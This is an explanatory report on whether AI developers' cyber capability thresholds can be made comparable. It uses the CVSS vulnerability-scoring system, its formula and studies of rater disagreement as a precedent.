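# Making cyber capability thresholds comparable across AI developers

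## Severity scores, capability thresholds and what it means for two ratings to agree

AI developers test their most advanced models for the ability to break into computer systems, and most large developers have published rules for what they will do when a model becomes good at it. These rules use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set by the developer in advance, at which a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI and Microsoft both call their two upper cyber levels High and Critical, but they define them separately, so their ratings may not match. They also respond to the ratings differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model at High, and also during development for a model at Critical. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) requires further review and safeguards before deployment at both levels,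 with tighter security at Critical.

Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty to words like "significant", which developers use to describe how much a model helps attackers without defining how much help they mean.

Software security has faced a related problem for about two decades. To address it, the field uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a few judgements about a software flaw into a score from 0 to 10. Different people scoring the same flaw should reach the same score, but often they do not. Researchers have measured how often they disagree, which makes CVSS a useful precedent for common ratings of AI models.

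### Scoring a software flaw

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone could use, deliberately or by accident, to cause damage. An exploit is a program or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the people who could fix it, so no patch exists when an attacker first uses it.

Large organisations learn of more vulnerabilities than they can repair at once, and a severity score helps them decide what to fix first. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2024) points out that too high a score draws staff away from more urgent work, while too low a score can leave a dangerous flaw open for too long. The current versions of CVSS group scores into named severity bands: Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). FIRST, the non-profit organisation that maintains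 CVSS, intends scoring to be "agnostic to the individual and their organization".

Several parties may score the same flaw. The organisation that registers it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, often the software's own vendor, can supply a score. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST, long added its own score to every entry, even those that already had one. NIST ended this practice in April 2026, after submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, though anyone may still request a separate score (NIST, 2026). Only the software's users know how they have installed it and what depends on it, so NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* covers only a flaw's innate characteristics and leaves each organisation to adjust the score for its own circumstances. A Critical flaw poses no danger if nobody runs the program, and the same page warns that CVSS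 "is not a measure of risk".

### Frontier safety frameworks

The closest AI counterpart to the CVSS specification is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out the severe dangers it will look for in its most capable models, how it will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first company policy that September. OpenAI published its own in December.

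In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish such documents. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets each company choose its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. Companies may base them on model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people will use the model. The text also says that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but doesn't specify who should be able to do so. A day later, 27 nations and the European Union agreed to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. That announcement gives chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight as examples, but doesn't include cyberattacks.

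By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. Regulation had also begun to reinforce these voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to "measurable" risk tiers. Both leave developers to write the tiers themselves. OpenAI responded in May 2026 with another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which grades cyber ability in Tiers 1 to 3, so the company now has two sets of labels for the same ability.

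Most frameworks share an "if-then" structure, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) splits into two decisions. If tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer must add safeguards. It must then judge whether the model with those safeguards is acceptable to deploy or train further. Microsoft, for example, starts with benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. Models that score at the frontier on these get a deeper assessment. It includes elicitation, in which testers tune the model, prompt it carefully and connect it to tools to bring out its full ability. Assessors also consider uplift, which is how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it. They then assign a level from Low to Critical. Microsoft may release a model rated Low or Medium under its ordinary rules.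 If the rating is High or Critical, it must add safeguards and evaluate the model again until the rating falls to Low or Medium. If it cannot achieve that, it has committed to pausing development and deployment.

OpenAI's levels measure ability, so a model can keep the label High after the company has added safeguards and released it. A Microsoft model of the same ability would have to come down to Medium or Low before release. Anyone comparing the published ratings without knowing at which stage each company made them will think the OpenAI model is more dangerous.

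The analogy with CVSS is limited because a severity score describes one flaw, whereas a capability threshold describes a system that may find or use many flaws, or may help with parts of an attack that need no software flaw, such as deceiving an employee. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) restates OpenAI's Critical level as referring to zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", so that level spans the whole severity scale. The basic CVSS score also covers qualities that stay constant over time, whereas a model's measured ability can rise after the test if somebody gives it better tools. OpenAI therefore treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound.

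Severity scores and capability thresholds also differ statistically. Many people can score the same published flaw with the same rulebook, but under the frameworks each developer rates its own models by its own rulebook, so there is usually no second rating of the same model on the same scale to compare with the first.

### What a threshold can measure

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. Developers could have based their thresholds on something else, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the main alternatives.

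Compute thresholds are the easiest to compare across companies because they measure the computation used to train a model, which means the same thing everywhere. But compute is a poor guide to danger. Better algorithms can produce a risky model with less compute than before, and a large model may have only harmless abilities, so the Forum recommends compute at best as a first filter. Microsoft uses it in roughly this way when it adapts an existing model, screening the result if the extra training took more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

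Risk thresholds cap the estimated likelihood and size of the harm itself, as aviation regulators do when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Those regulators have long records of failures to work from, while AI developers have little comparable data and face human opponents who adapt. OpenAI's governance framework specifies a size, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but its definition doesn't quantify the likelihood.

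An outcome threshold is defined by a harmful event, and a model reaches it if it would make that event possible. Meta uses thresholds of this kind, and one of its outcomes is the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. This approach ties the test to real damage, but it requires building a realistic scenario for each outcome.

Capability thresholds have become the most common choice because capability tracks risk better than compute does and is easier to measure than risk itself. Capability is still a proxy that doesn't always reflect how people will actually use a model, and two companies with equally capable models may face quite different risks.

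### Four meanings of "comparable"

People who ask for comparable ratings may want the same definition, the same test, the same result when someone repeats the test, or the same decision at the cut-off. A rating system can have some of these without the others.

Two developers can word a threshold identically and still mean different things by it. Uplift, for instance, is measured against a baseline of the tools and knowledge that attackers already have. When the Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members in June 2025, Anthropic measured a model's initial risk against a fixed baseline from 2023, while Microsoft measured it against whatever was currently available, including models that anyone can download. If both used the same threshold wording, then as free tools improved, the same new model would show less and less uplift against Microsoft's baseline but the same uplift as before against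 Anthropic's. A moving baseline also allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which a series of models could each add a little risk without crossing the threshold while the total risk grew.

Developers also use different tests. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members cite in cyber evaluations, though it does not claim the list is complete. Only two of the nine appear under more than one company, and one of those, SWE-bench Verified, tests ordinary software repair. OpenAI and Microsoft have none in common. Using the same benchmark would not remove the problem, because developers also differ in how they elicit a model's capabilities. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A model with hacking tools and a tuned prompt may succeed where the same model without them fails. The Forum says this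 lack of standardisation makes results hard to compare between developers.

A test can give a different result when it is repeated, even if every detail is identical. Language models do not answer the same way each time, so Microsoft admits a benchmark to its initial screening only if it has enough prompts to allow for the variation. Human raters also vary. Nine months after their main survey, Wunder and colleagues asked 59 of the participants to score the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings, even though the scale has a written manual. Expert judgement may therefore not be enough to make a rating scheme stable.

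Even when two developers use the same definition and test and get the same result, their ratings can differ because they set different cutoffs. Under version 2 of CVSS, the NVD labelled every score from 7.0 to 10.0 High. Version 3 introduced Critical at 9.0, so a 9.5 became Critical instead of High. A rating can also depend on how cautious the rater is. If a vendor withholds all details of a flaw, the NVD assumes the worst and gives it a 10.0. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in a forthcoming model, Astra, and tightened its controls. That may well be the right policy for safety, but such a rating combines what the rater found with what it could not rule out, so a less cautious developer with the same evidence would publish a lower one.

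### Measuring agreement

How closely two raters appear to agree depends heavily on which kind of agreement one measures. In an invented example, two raters score the same six flaws and sort them into the current CVSS bands.

| Flaw | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 (Low) | 4.4 (Medium) |
| 2 | 3.6 (Low) | 5.1 (Medium) |
| 3 | 5.0 (Medium) | 7.0 (High) |
| 4 | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.9 (High) |
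| 5 | 7.8 (High) | 9.1 (Critical) |
| 6 | 8.6 (High) | 9.6 (Critical) |

The raters rank the flaws in the same order but place none of them in the same band, because Rater B scores every flaw one to two points higher. The disagreement is harmless if their employer only wants to know which flaw to repair first. But if the employer calls in the emergency team for anything rated High or above, Rater A would send the team out for two flaws and Rater B for four.

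Percentage agreement is the share of items to which both raters give the same rating. Here it is 0% for the bands and 67% for the emergency decision, on which the raters differ only over flaws 3 and 4. The measure is easy to understand, but chance can inflate it. Two raters who each pick one AI model in ten at random and call it dangerous will agree about 82% of the time, almost always because both have called the model safe. A high percentage can therefore mean very little for thresholds that few models reach.

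Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that luck would produce. The best known, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that. In the emergency decision, Rater A says yes to a third of the flaws and Rater B to two thirds. By chance alone they would agree 44% of the time (both yes in 2/9 of cases and both no in 2/9), so the observed agreement of 67% gives a kappa of 0.40. For the bands, kappa is about −0.29.

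Cohen's kappa is for two raters. For a larger group, Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of the actual ratings with the spread expected if everyone chose at random among the permitted values. They asked raters whether a certain flaw in the Google Chrome browser counts as open to attack over a network or only locally. Of the 99 people who rated it, about 70% said network and 30% said local, so two raters drawn at random from that group would agree only 58% of the time. The spread was about two thirds of what random choice would give, so Finn's coefficient was 0.33, which is "poor" on the scale the researchers used.

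Finn's coefficient also accounts for how far apart two ratings are, which the simple form of kappa does not. If one rater calls a flaw Critical, simple kappa counts the disagreement as equally large whether the other rater calls it High or Low. The second disagreement is much more serious on an ordered scale where each step up brings heavier safeguards.

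## How a vulnerability is scored and why trained scorers differ

To give a flaw a CVSS score, a person reads about it and answers eight multiple-choice questions. A fixed formula turns the answers into a number, so two people who choose the same answers always get the same score. If their scores differ, they must have understood the flaw or the questions differently. Most research on these differences concerns versions 3.0 and 3.1, which share one base formula. FIRST's 2019 specification for version 3.1 sets out the questions, the permitted answers and the arithmetic.

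### From eight answers to one score

FIRST calls the eight questions base metrics. Four are about how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw, and three are about the damage. The eighth, Scope, is about whether the damage spreads past a security boundary, for example from one program to the operating system beneath it. The answers to every question except Scope have numerical weights.

| Metric | What the rater decides | Permitted values and weights |
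|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How close the attacker must be | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62 (0.68), High 0.27 (0.50) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
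| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged, Changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information leaks | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much data the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far the service stops working | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

The weights in brackets for Privileges Required apply when Scope is Changed. "Adjacent" means the attacker has to be on the same local network, and "Local" means the attack works through files or access on the machine itself.

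The formula first combines the three kinds of damage into an impact sub-score (ISS):

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

One High answer gives 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91, so each further kind of damage adds less than the one before. Scope determines what happens next:

If Scope is Unchanged: Impact = 6.42 × ISS

If Scope is Changed: Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15

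The weights for the other four metrics go into a single product:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If Impact is zero or below, the score is 0. Otherwise the formula adds Impact and Exploitability, multiplies the sum by 1.08 if Scope is Changed, caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to the next tenth. The High rating begins at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

The committee that maintains CVSS based the formula's constants on its own severity judgments, not on a theory of how attacks work. It sorted a number of real vulnerabilities into severity groups, and the consultancy Deloitte then helped it adjust the constants until the formula roughly reproduced those groups. The committee accepted deviations of up to 0.5 points. According to FIRST, a combination of answers that the committee considered High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3, which extends into the Medium and Critical bands.

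The answers can be combined in 2,592 ways, but only 101 scores are possible, so very different flaws can get the same score. FIRST therefore requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the answers, in a line of abbreviations called a vector.

FIRST also tells raters to assume that the attacker already knows about the flaw and the target's general configuration and default defences, that the software has whatever settings the attack needs, and that the damage is the reasonable worst case. Two optional groups of metrics can adjust the score. Temporal metrics account for things that change over time, such as whether a patch exists, and can only lower the score, by about a fifth at most. Environmental metrics adjust for an organisation's own circumstances.

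### How one answer moves a flaw out of Critical

CVE-2022-36446 is a flaw in Webmin, a tool for administering servers through a web browser, and it lets an attacker run commands on the server. The NVD scored it 9.8. cve.yack.one's *CVE-2022-36446* (2022), a copy of the NVD record, lists the answers behind that score: Network, Low complexity, no privileges, no user interaction, Scope Unchanged, and High for all three kinds of damage. The arithmetic is:

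ISS = 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.915

Impact = 6.42 × 0.915 = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8.

In *Who to Trust?*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Baines objects that the attacker has to log in first, and corrects the score to 7.2. The only change to Privileges Required that produces this score is from None to High, which means the attacker needs something like an administrator's account. If an ordinary account were enough, Low would be correct.

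| Privileges Required | Exploitability | Impact | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Low | 2.84 | 5.87 | 8.8 | High |
| High | 1.23 | 5.87 | 7.2 | High |

Changing just one of the eight answers lowers the flaw's score by up to 2.6 points and drops it one severity band. An organisation that repairs Critical flaws first would now repair this one after them.

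A rater could easily miss the login requirement because NVD's *CVE-2022-36446 Detail* describes the flaw in one short sentence about missing HTML escaping and doesn't mention who can reach the affected page. If Baines is right, the error also persists in *CVE-2022-36446* (2022), an entry in the vulnerability database of the security company Mend. The entry, last updated in July 2026, still lists None under Privileges Required and shows scores of 9.8 under version 3 and 9.3 under version 4.0, both Critical.

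### Is the equation to blame?

Some critics of CVSS fault the formula itself. Its inputs are ordered categories. Network is worse than Adjacent, but nobody has shown that it is worse by 0.23, or that multiplying its weight by the weight for privileges makes sense. FIRST has never explained the individual weights, or why one term has an exponent of 15.

In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, a NIST report, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested the formula against the judgement of twelve members of the CVSS committee, which maintains it. Jonathan Spring had earlier been the lead author of one of the main critiques. The members compared vectors rather than real flaws, so they didn't have to look anything up or fill in any metrics. The vectors were the 66 that occurred most often in the NVD, and together they covered 90% of its entries with version 3.1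 scores.

A program showed each expert two vectors at a time. The expert rated the severity of one relative to the other on a five-point scale from much less severe to much more severe, with equal as the midpoint, and was supposed to rely on personal opinion and ignore the existing scores. The experts took 3.5 hours on average, but one finished in 43 minutes and another took eight hours. A voting procedure then merged the twelve rankings into one, with 16 groups of equally severe vectors.

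The researchers then looked for scores that followed the merged ranking while staying as close as possible to the real CVSS scores. Minimising the average gap brought it to 0.13 points, and minimising the largest gap brought it to 0.40. The real and fitted scores fell into the same band for 65 of the 66 vectors. The exception had a CVSS score of 6.8 (Medium) and a fitted score of 7.2 (High), 0.2 points outside its band and well within the 0.5 that FIRST allows. Leaving out one expert at a time barely changed the average gap but raised the largest gap to 0.52 on average.

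Mell and colleagues agree with the critics that arithmetic on ordered categories is usually invalid and that the way the committee created the formula was opaque. They argue that this doesn't matter as long as people use the scores to rank flaws, because the formula has been tested and ranks them much as the experts do. Users can therefore rely on it for that purpose without understanding how it works.

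That answer is reasonable for someone deciding which flaw to repair first. It is less convincing for the bands, because a ranking can be correct even if the bands are wrong. The experts never placed a vector in a band, and the researchers chose the comparison scores for their closeness to CVSS. The study also did not test the 2,430 less common vectors that score above zero.

The merged ranking also hides how often the experts disagreed. On average, two experts differed on 22.5% of the pairs of vectors, and on 14.4% they ranked the pair in opposite orders. These experts were the maintainers of the standard, and they were comparing flaws that somebody had already reduced to eight answers. One of them had used the whole scale backwards, and the researchers reversed that ranking after checking with the expert. They noticed the error because the ranking contradicted the others on 82% of pairs,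 a comparison that isn't possible when one person scores alone.

### Ambiguous definitions

If the formula does roughly what its maintainers want, the larger differences between scores have to come from the answers scorers give. To find out where scorers disagree, Wunder and colleagues first asked three experienced users which metrics cause arguments at work, and then had 18 more score ten trial flaws. Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope stood out, so the main survey concentrated on these three, using common types of flaw that the researchers expected to be troublesome. The results therefore show how badly scorers can disagree on common flaws, but they probably overstate the disagreement on an average metric.

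The survey ran in the winter of 2020/21. All 196 participants used CVSS at the time and had 6.5 years of experience on average. Half considered themselves advanced or expert users. Each participant scored four of eight vulnerabilities from a short description.

Several of the disagreements concern cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's code run in the browser of someone using a legitimate website. In the reflected form, the victim has to click on a prepared link. In the stored form, the code is already on the website, so the victim only has to visit it.

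| Flaw | Metric | How raters split | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Acrobat, malicious document | Attack Vector | 60% Local, 40% Network | 0.21 |
| Banking app, intercepted connection | Attack Vector | 60% Network, nearly 30% Adjacent | 0.75 |
| Reflected cross-site scripting | User Interaction | 76% Required | 0.25 |
| Stored cross-site scripting | User Interaction | 58% Required | 0.02 |
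| Five flaws | Scope | about 60% Unchanged, 40% Changed on each | 0.04 to 0.08 |

In the stored case, the dispute is over whether visiting a web page counts as "interaction". FIRST's worked examples count it, but 42% of the raters disagreed or didn't know. The Acrobat flaw is similarly ambiguous because the document usually arrives over the internet, while the faulty program only reads a file on the victim's own computer. FIRST's examples classify the Acrobat flaw as Local and the similar Chrome flaw, on which raters split 70 to 30, as Network. The guidance that helps distinguish such cases is spread over several documents.

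The banking app has a far better coefficient than the rest mostly because of how Finn's coefficient weighs disagreements. It treats Adjacent as one step from Network and Local as two, so it counts the Acrobat split as a larger disagreement, even though the raters were about as divided on the banking app.

Raters agreed least on Scope. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The split between answers was nearly the same for every flaw, even though the correct answer was Changed for the two cross-site scripting flaws and Unchanged for the other three. Many raters seem to have had a habitual answer that they gave whatever the flaw. Another participant had never scored anything as Changed.

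Whether a disagreement between scorers matters depends on where the score falls within its severity band. FIRST's own answers give the Chrome flaw a score of 8.8, which is High. Changing Network to Local lowers the score to 7.8, which is still High. Changing Scope, the confusing metric, from Unchanged to Changed raises it to 9.6, which is Critical.

Differences in these choices add up to different severity labels. In *CVSS main survey results*, the raw data published by Wunder and colleagues, the 97 raters scored the reflected cross-site scripting flaw that the NVD scored 6.1 (Medium). Their answers produced all five labels: None for 3 raters, Low for 3, Medium for 49, High for 31 and Critical for 11.

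Raters were also confused about what belongs on the scale. Two of the eight items described missing protections or needless disclosures, which make another attack easier but do no damage by themselves. Under FIRST's rules, a flaw that does no damage scores 0, but only 9.2% and 7.1% of raters gave these items that score. Most rated them Low, Medium or High. One participant admitted to choosing Physical as the Attack Vector to force a Low score. A rater who works backwards like this has already decided on the severity, so the eight metric answers no longer explain it.

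FIRST has since changed some of the disputed metrics. Version 4.0, published in November 2023, has no Scope metric. As Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains, raters now judge damage to the vulnerable system and to subsequent systems separately, so they give six answers about damage instead of three. User Interaction now has three values, None, Passive and Active, and Passive covers a victim who merely visits an infected page. A new metric, Attack Requirements, covers conditions in the target's set-up that the attack depends on.

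FIRST's specification for version 4.0 of the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* also changes the optional metrics. It replaces the Temporal group with a Threat group and adds Supplemental metrics that do not affect the score. If nobody fills in the Threat and Environmental metrics, the calculation uses the most severe values for them.

These changes address some of the participants' complaints about version 3.1, but they also give raters more questions to disagree about. In May 2024, the laboratory where Wunder works, at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU), began recruiting CVSS users through its *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024) for a study of the new version's reliability. The agreement figures here all come from version 3, so they cannot show whether raters score more consistently with version 4.0.

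### Missing information

Better definitions would not have helped a rater who didn't know that the Webmin attack requires a login. Wunder and colleagues left Attack Complexity, Privileges Required and the three damage metrics out of their analysis of agreement because the right answers depend on knowing the software. The participants' comments support this choice. They complained of missing context 67 times for the damage metrics, 18 times for Attack Complexity and 16 times for Privileges Required, but only three to nine times each for Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope.

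In the raw data, some of the omitted metrics appear just as contentious. For the reflected cross-site scripting flaw, 35 raters answered High for Confidentiality, 48 Low and 14 None. But raters mostly agree when the description gives the facts and the question is clear. On the same flaw, 93 of the 97 agreed that the Attack Vector was Network, and 92 agreed that the attacker, described as "unauthenticated", needed no privileges.

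Raters also have to decide how to score a flaw when they lack information about it. When there was too little information to classify a flaw, all the groups in the training experiment described below gave it a higher score than the CVSS committee did. The NVD similarly assumes the worst when a vendor withholds all details.

### Different assumptions about the environment

Two raters can understand the metric and have the same facts but still picture different situations. The banking app did not check the server's identity, so somebody on the route between them could read the traffic. One participant explained that such an attack is "most likely to occur on an adjacent network". That may well be true, but FIRST's rule is to score the most distant possible attack, so the answer is Network whenever the attack can come from further away.

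Analysts can make a similar mistake when they score damage. FIRST gives the example of a service that runs with administrator rights by default, so an attacker who takes it over can do anything. An organisation that runs the same service with reduced rights may lower all three damage answers from High to Low, but only in the Environmental metrics. For a flaw with the NVD's answers for Webmin, this would lower the score from 9.8 to 7.3. Both scores are correct for their own purposes, but if an analyst enters the local answers as base metrics, everyone else who reads the score will underestimate the flaw.

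The way companies use CVSS may encourage analysts to let local conditions influence base scores. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 70% of participants wanted to adapt base scores with at least one of the optional metric groups, but only 55% used the optional scores at work. An analyst who is not allowed to record local conditions separately has some reason to account for them in the base answers. The survey did not test whether analysts do this.

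### The same rater nine months later

In Wunder and colleagues' follow-up in autumn 2021, the 59 returning participants scored two flaws they had scored before, along with two new ones included to make the old ones harder to recognise. Of these participants, 68% changed the severity band of at least one flaw. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 (43%) changed. The rate ranged from 34% for the least disputed flaw to 56% for the most disputed.

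Of the ratings that changed, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the raters had not simply become stricter. The changes also don't appear to come from a careless minority. About 68% of people with two ratings changed at least one, which is the share expected if each rating had the same 43% chance of changing. Some caution is needed because the researchers deliberately picked flaws that had already divided people in the main survey. Still, the raters were working professionals reading the same text under the same rules.

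In the NIST study, the expert who had finished in 43 minutes offered to redo the whole comparison more carefully, and spent 48 minutes on it. The second ranking differed from the first on 27.9% of pairs. This expert's original ranking had differed from those of the other eleven on 35.2% of pairs, the highest rate in the group. Much of what looked like an unusual view of severity may therefore have been noise.

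Using several raters helps reduce this kind of variation, which a clearer manual or a fuller description would not remove entirely. As Mell and colleagues merged the rankings of more experts, the gap between the merged ranking and the CVSS scores shrank, then began to level off. Many companies already do something similar informally. In Wunder and colleagues' survey, 55% of participants said that coworkers always or often review their base scores, so the scores that companies publish may be steadier than those one person produces alone in a questionnaire.

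### What training and experience change

*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) compared how three groups scored vulnerabilities using CVSS version 3: 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students on a master's course in information security, and 19 professionals, who typically had about six years in the field. None had used CVSS version 3 before. All attended the same introductory seminar and received a summary of the metrics.

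Each participant then had 90 minutes to score 30 vulnerabilities from their short public descriptions alone. The researchers drew the 30 at random from the 100 that the CVSS committee had used to develop the standard, and treated the committee's answers as correct. They left out Scope because, as Wunder and colleagues report, even the committee's experts could not agree on how to apply it. Removing incomplete and invalid answers left 1,924 assessments.

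The table gives the average distance from the committee's answer, in steps along the list of permitted values. Attack Complexity and User Interaction have only two values, so for them the average distance is the share of wrong answers.

| Metric | Computer science students | Security students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Attack Complexity | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
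| Privileges Required | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| User Interaction | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Confidentiality | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Integrity | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Availability | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Security knowledge cut the odds of an error by 30% to 60%, depending on the metric. Professional experience added little to what the security students had already learned, except on User Interaction. Even the professionals got more than a third of the Attack Complexity answers wrong, although that metric has only two options.

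The errors affected the final scores less than this suggests. Most were off by a single step, and mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. The researchers illustrate this with one flaw and the answers of one randomly chosen member of each group. Assuming that Scope is Unchanged, the committee's answers give a score of 7.8. The security student made one mistake and would have scored it 7.3, the professional made a different one and would have scored it 8.4, and all three scores are High. The computer science student reported being confident but got all seven answers wrong, which gives a score of 5.0.

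That student was an exception, as the untrained group was confident in only 26% of its assessments, compared with about half in the other two groups. Confidence, training and the type of flaw together accounted for only 4% to 13% of the variation in errors, depending on the metric. Differences between individuals and between descriptions accounted for considerably more.

Among the professionals, particular skills mattered more than job titles. Those who knew more about attack techniques had almost 60% lower odds of an error on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity. Each year of experience lowered the odds of an error on User Interaction and Privileges Required by roughly 20%. These estimates are not very reliable because they come from only the 13 professionals who completed a questionnaire about themselves.

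Wunder and colleagues studied a much larger sample of people who already used CVSS and found no effect of experience. Neither years of using CVSS, attendance at FIRST's training course, nor self-rated knowledge of the documentation predicted how many answers a participant got right. The two results may be compatible. Security experience may help someone who is new to the scale, while further years of using the scale add little, particularly if nobody tells the rater which answers were wrong.

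Survey participants who said they used the official documentation while scoring did better, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Those who correctly answered more of seven questions about the documentation's rules also did better. Careful people may both look things up and score well, so this does not prove that reading the documentation would improve everyone's scoring. If reading it does help, many scorers could benefit, because about 30% of participants had never read it and only a quarter used it while scoring. When asked what the Availability metric covers, 38% answered correctly, while 57% included access to data, although FIRST restricts the metric to the operation of the service.

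Together, the personal factors explained only 12% of the variation in accuracy. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency has more to do with the metrics and their documentation than with the scorers. This seems right for Scope, where experienced users did little better than chance. It explains the follow-up less well, unless an unclear question also leads the same person to answer differently at different times.

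In the survey, 85% of participants thought CVSS was inconsistent, and one called it a "veneer of objectivity" over the scorer's own opinion. Yet 80% considered it useful for assessing vulnerabilities, and over 70% wanted to keep using it. Several valued it as a common language for telling customers how serious a flaw is, and one liked its questions but not its scores.

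## Disagreement between vulnerability databases and between scoring systems

For years, the NVD rescored flaws that somebody else had already scored, which left tens of thousands of flaws with two official scores. More than half of those pairs disagree, even though organisations that publish severity scores have more time than someone filling in a researcher's questionnaire, colleagues who check the work and, if they wrote the software, access to its code.

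### Why one flaw has several official scores

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue of software flaws, and it gives each flaw a CVE number. To keep up with the volume, the CVE programme lets other organisations issue the numbers. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) reports that there were 458 of these numbering authorities in 40 countries by mid-2025. Most are vendors registering flaws in their own products. Others are open-source projects, security researchers, emergency response teams and companies that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The authority that issues the number also describes the flaw and may add a CVSS score.

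The NVD began to display the authority's score beside its own in November 2019. It marks one as primary and the other as secondary. According to Debricked, a company that checks software components for known flaws, the NVD's score is normally the primary one. An authority's score can replace it only after the authority has shown over time that it scores as the NVD's analysts do. Vendors can therefore earn precedence by agreeing with the NVD even when the NVD is wrong.

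Baines examined the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for VulnCheck and found that almost 25,000 of the 120,000 entries with CVSS version 3 scores had both a primary and a secondary score, and that 56% of those pairs conflicted. VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data and maintains a list of corrected scores, so it has a commercial reason to point out errors. But academic researchers found a similar rate. Zhang and colleagues compared scores for 43,997 flaws that both the NVD and a numbering authority had scored by January 2025, and found that 26,931 (61%) differed.

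In one of Baines's examples, the NVD scored a Microsoft flaw 9.1 (Critical) and Microsoft scored it 7.5 (High), with no explanation in the entry. Baines suspected that vendors would score their own software more accurately, and tested this on a metric with one correct value. Cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a logged-in user's browser into sending a command, both need a victim to do something, so User Interaction should be Required. It was wrong in 1.1% of the primary scores and 15.0% of the secondary scores.

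The NVD was much more reliable than the authorities on this point, but the check covers only one metric. Practitioners in Wunder and colleagues' survey disagreed over whether merely visiting an infected page counts as interaction, so some of the 15% may come from a different reading of the rule rather than carelessness.

### How scores depend on the scorer

Zhang and colleagues were able to compare 266 numbering authorities with the NVD. For 194 of them (73%), the authority and the NVD rated the typical flaw differently on at least one of the eight CVSS metrics. The rate of disagreement and the metric in dispute varied greatly between authorities.

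| Numbering authority | Flaws compared | Metric with most disagreement | Share of flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDB | 4,742 | Confidentiality | 82% |
| Samsung Mobile | 872 | Privileges Required | 52% |
| Intel | 540 | Attack Complexity | 50% |
| Wordfence | 2,132 | User Interaction | 45% |
| GitHub | 5,441 | Availability | 24% |
| Oracle | 335 | Attack Complexity | under 1% |

When they disagreed with the NVD, vendors and emergency response teams tended to score flaws about 1.2 points higher, and researchers about 1.1 points lower. A gap of that size can move a flaw into another severity band. These are averages from a statistical model that accounts for only 12% of the variation in the gaps, so who scored a flaw is only a weak predictor of the gap.

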